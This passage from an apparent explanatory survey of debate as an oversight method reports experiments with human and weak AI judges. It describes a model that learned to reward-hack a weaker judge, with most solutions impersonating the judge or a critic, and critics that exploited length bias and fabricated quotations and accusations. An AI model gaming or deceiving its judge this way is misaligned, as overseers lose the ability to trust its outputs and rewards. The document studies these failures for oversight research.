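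Only 30% of the judges could say which side had used a trick, and they chose the side that used it less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%). Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is less certain than it looks, because each story had a fixed speaking order and there were only four stories, two for each order. Judges who based their explanation on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, but the study didn't test this.

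### Weak AI judges

Developers who train AI systems need far more verdicts than people can supply, so several researchers have replaced the human judge with a weaker model. In the next two studies, all the judges are models and every task has an answer that a computer can check.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a weak judge could tell if a stronger model's answer was right, without training any models. One copy of the stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. In the debates, a second copy acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The baseline was open consultancy, which had no critic. The last column gives the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

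| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The critic helped only when it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its objections. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement as if it were testimony and to check less than it had without a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests that overseers should check a critic's objections. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

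Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve competition-style maths problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the model earned a reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. The judge's approval kept rising, but the share of correct answers eventually fell. The model had learned to earn rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic.

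In the debate version, the same model was also trained to play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge who had read a critic | 74.7% |
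| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the 4.7-point performance gap between the first and last rows, a gain of about two percentage points. They consider it more important that accuracy held up, because developers without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop the baseline training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they may also have kept critics from explaining subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training probably normally results in the critic fooling the judge. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and accusations. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's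 verdicts in that case, which differs from Elasky and colleagues' finding about further rounds.

Debate has been less helpful to AI judges on questions of general knowledge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, but the small open model Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and most of the other models showed no significant change. Debate's success with AI judges is therefore weak evidence that it will help people, and vice versa.

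### Debating a conditional answer

The judges in these experiments never assessed a conditional question whose condition might be false. Researchers scored them against known answers in every experiment, and in the training experiments needed those answers to detect when the model had started to fool the judge. How well debate works for conditional assessments therefore has to be inferred from related cases.

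Debate should work best when non-experts can check the disputed step whether or not the condition is true. Suppose the engineer says that if the contractor has repaired the leak, the dam's risk of failure is 1%. An opponent replies that this figure applies to dams with a clay core, and that the construction drawings show a core of sand. The council can check the drawings whether or not the contractor has repaired the leak.

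Other steps can be checked only if the condition holds. The engineer might claim that the repair would bring the water pressure inside the dam down to a safe level. If the repair is never made, no gauge can show whether the claim is true. The council then has to choose whichever opinion sounds more plausible, and jargon or a longer argument can sway it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't help here, because it assumes that people judge the final claim correctly. Like attempts to elicit latent knowledge, debate is also limited by what the judge can recognise as true, because an opponent gains nothing by mentioning a fact that the judge could never recognise.

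The closest experiment is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which used a language model as the judge and subjective questions with no correct answers. The researchers could therefore measure which side persuaded the judge, but not whether the judge was right to be persuaded. The judge's prior beliefs significantly influenced the outcome. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. That would favour the truth if their beliefs were accurate, but two copies of one model could both be wrong about how a repaired dam behaves.

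A debater can also win by changing the subject. The engineer's opponent might say that the contractor has lied before, which is a good reason to doubt that the repair took place but no reason for the council to raise the 1%. The council should hold two debates, one on whether the repair took place and one on what follows if it did, and then combine the results with the law of total probability. Neither side has reason to question the repair in the second debate, so the council can't use that debate to decide whether to rely on the repair.

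Researchers could test this with simulated worlds like those in which Lee and colleagues tested AI forecasters. Two models would argue about how likely one civilization in a game is to fall if another breaks a treaty, and people who had never played the game would estimate the probability. The researchers could then run the game a thousand times with the treaty broken and compare those estimates with how often the civilization fell, even if both civilizations kept the treaty in the original game.
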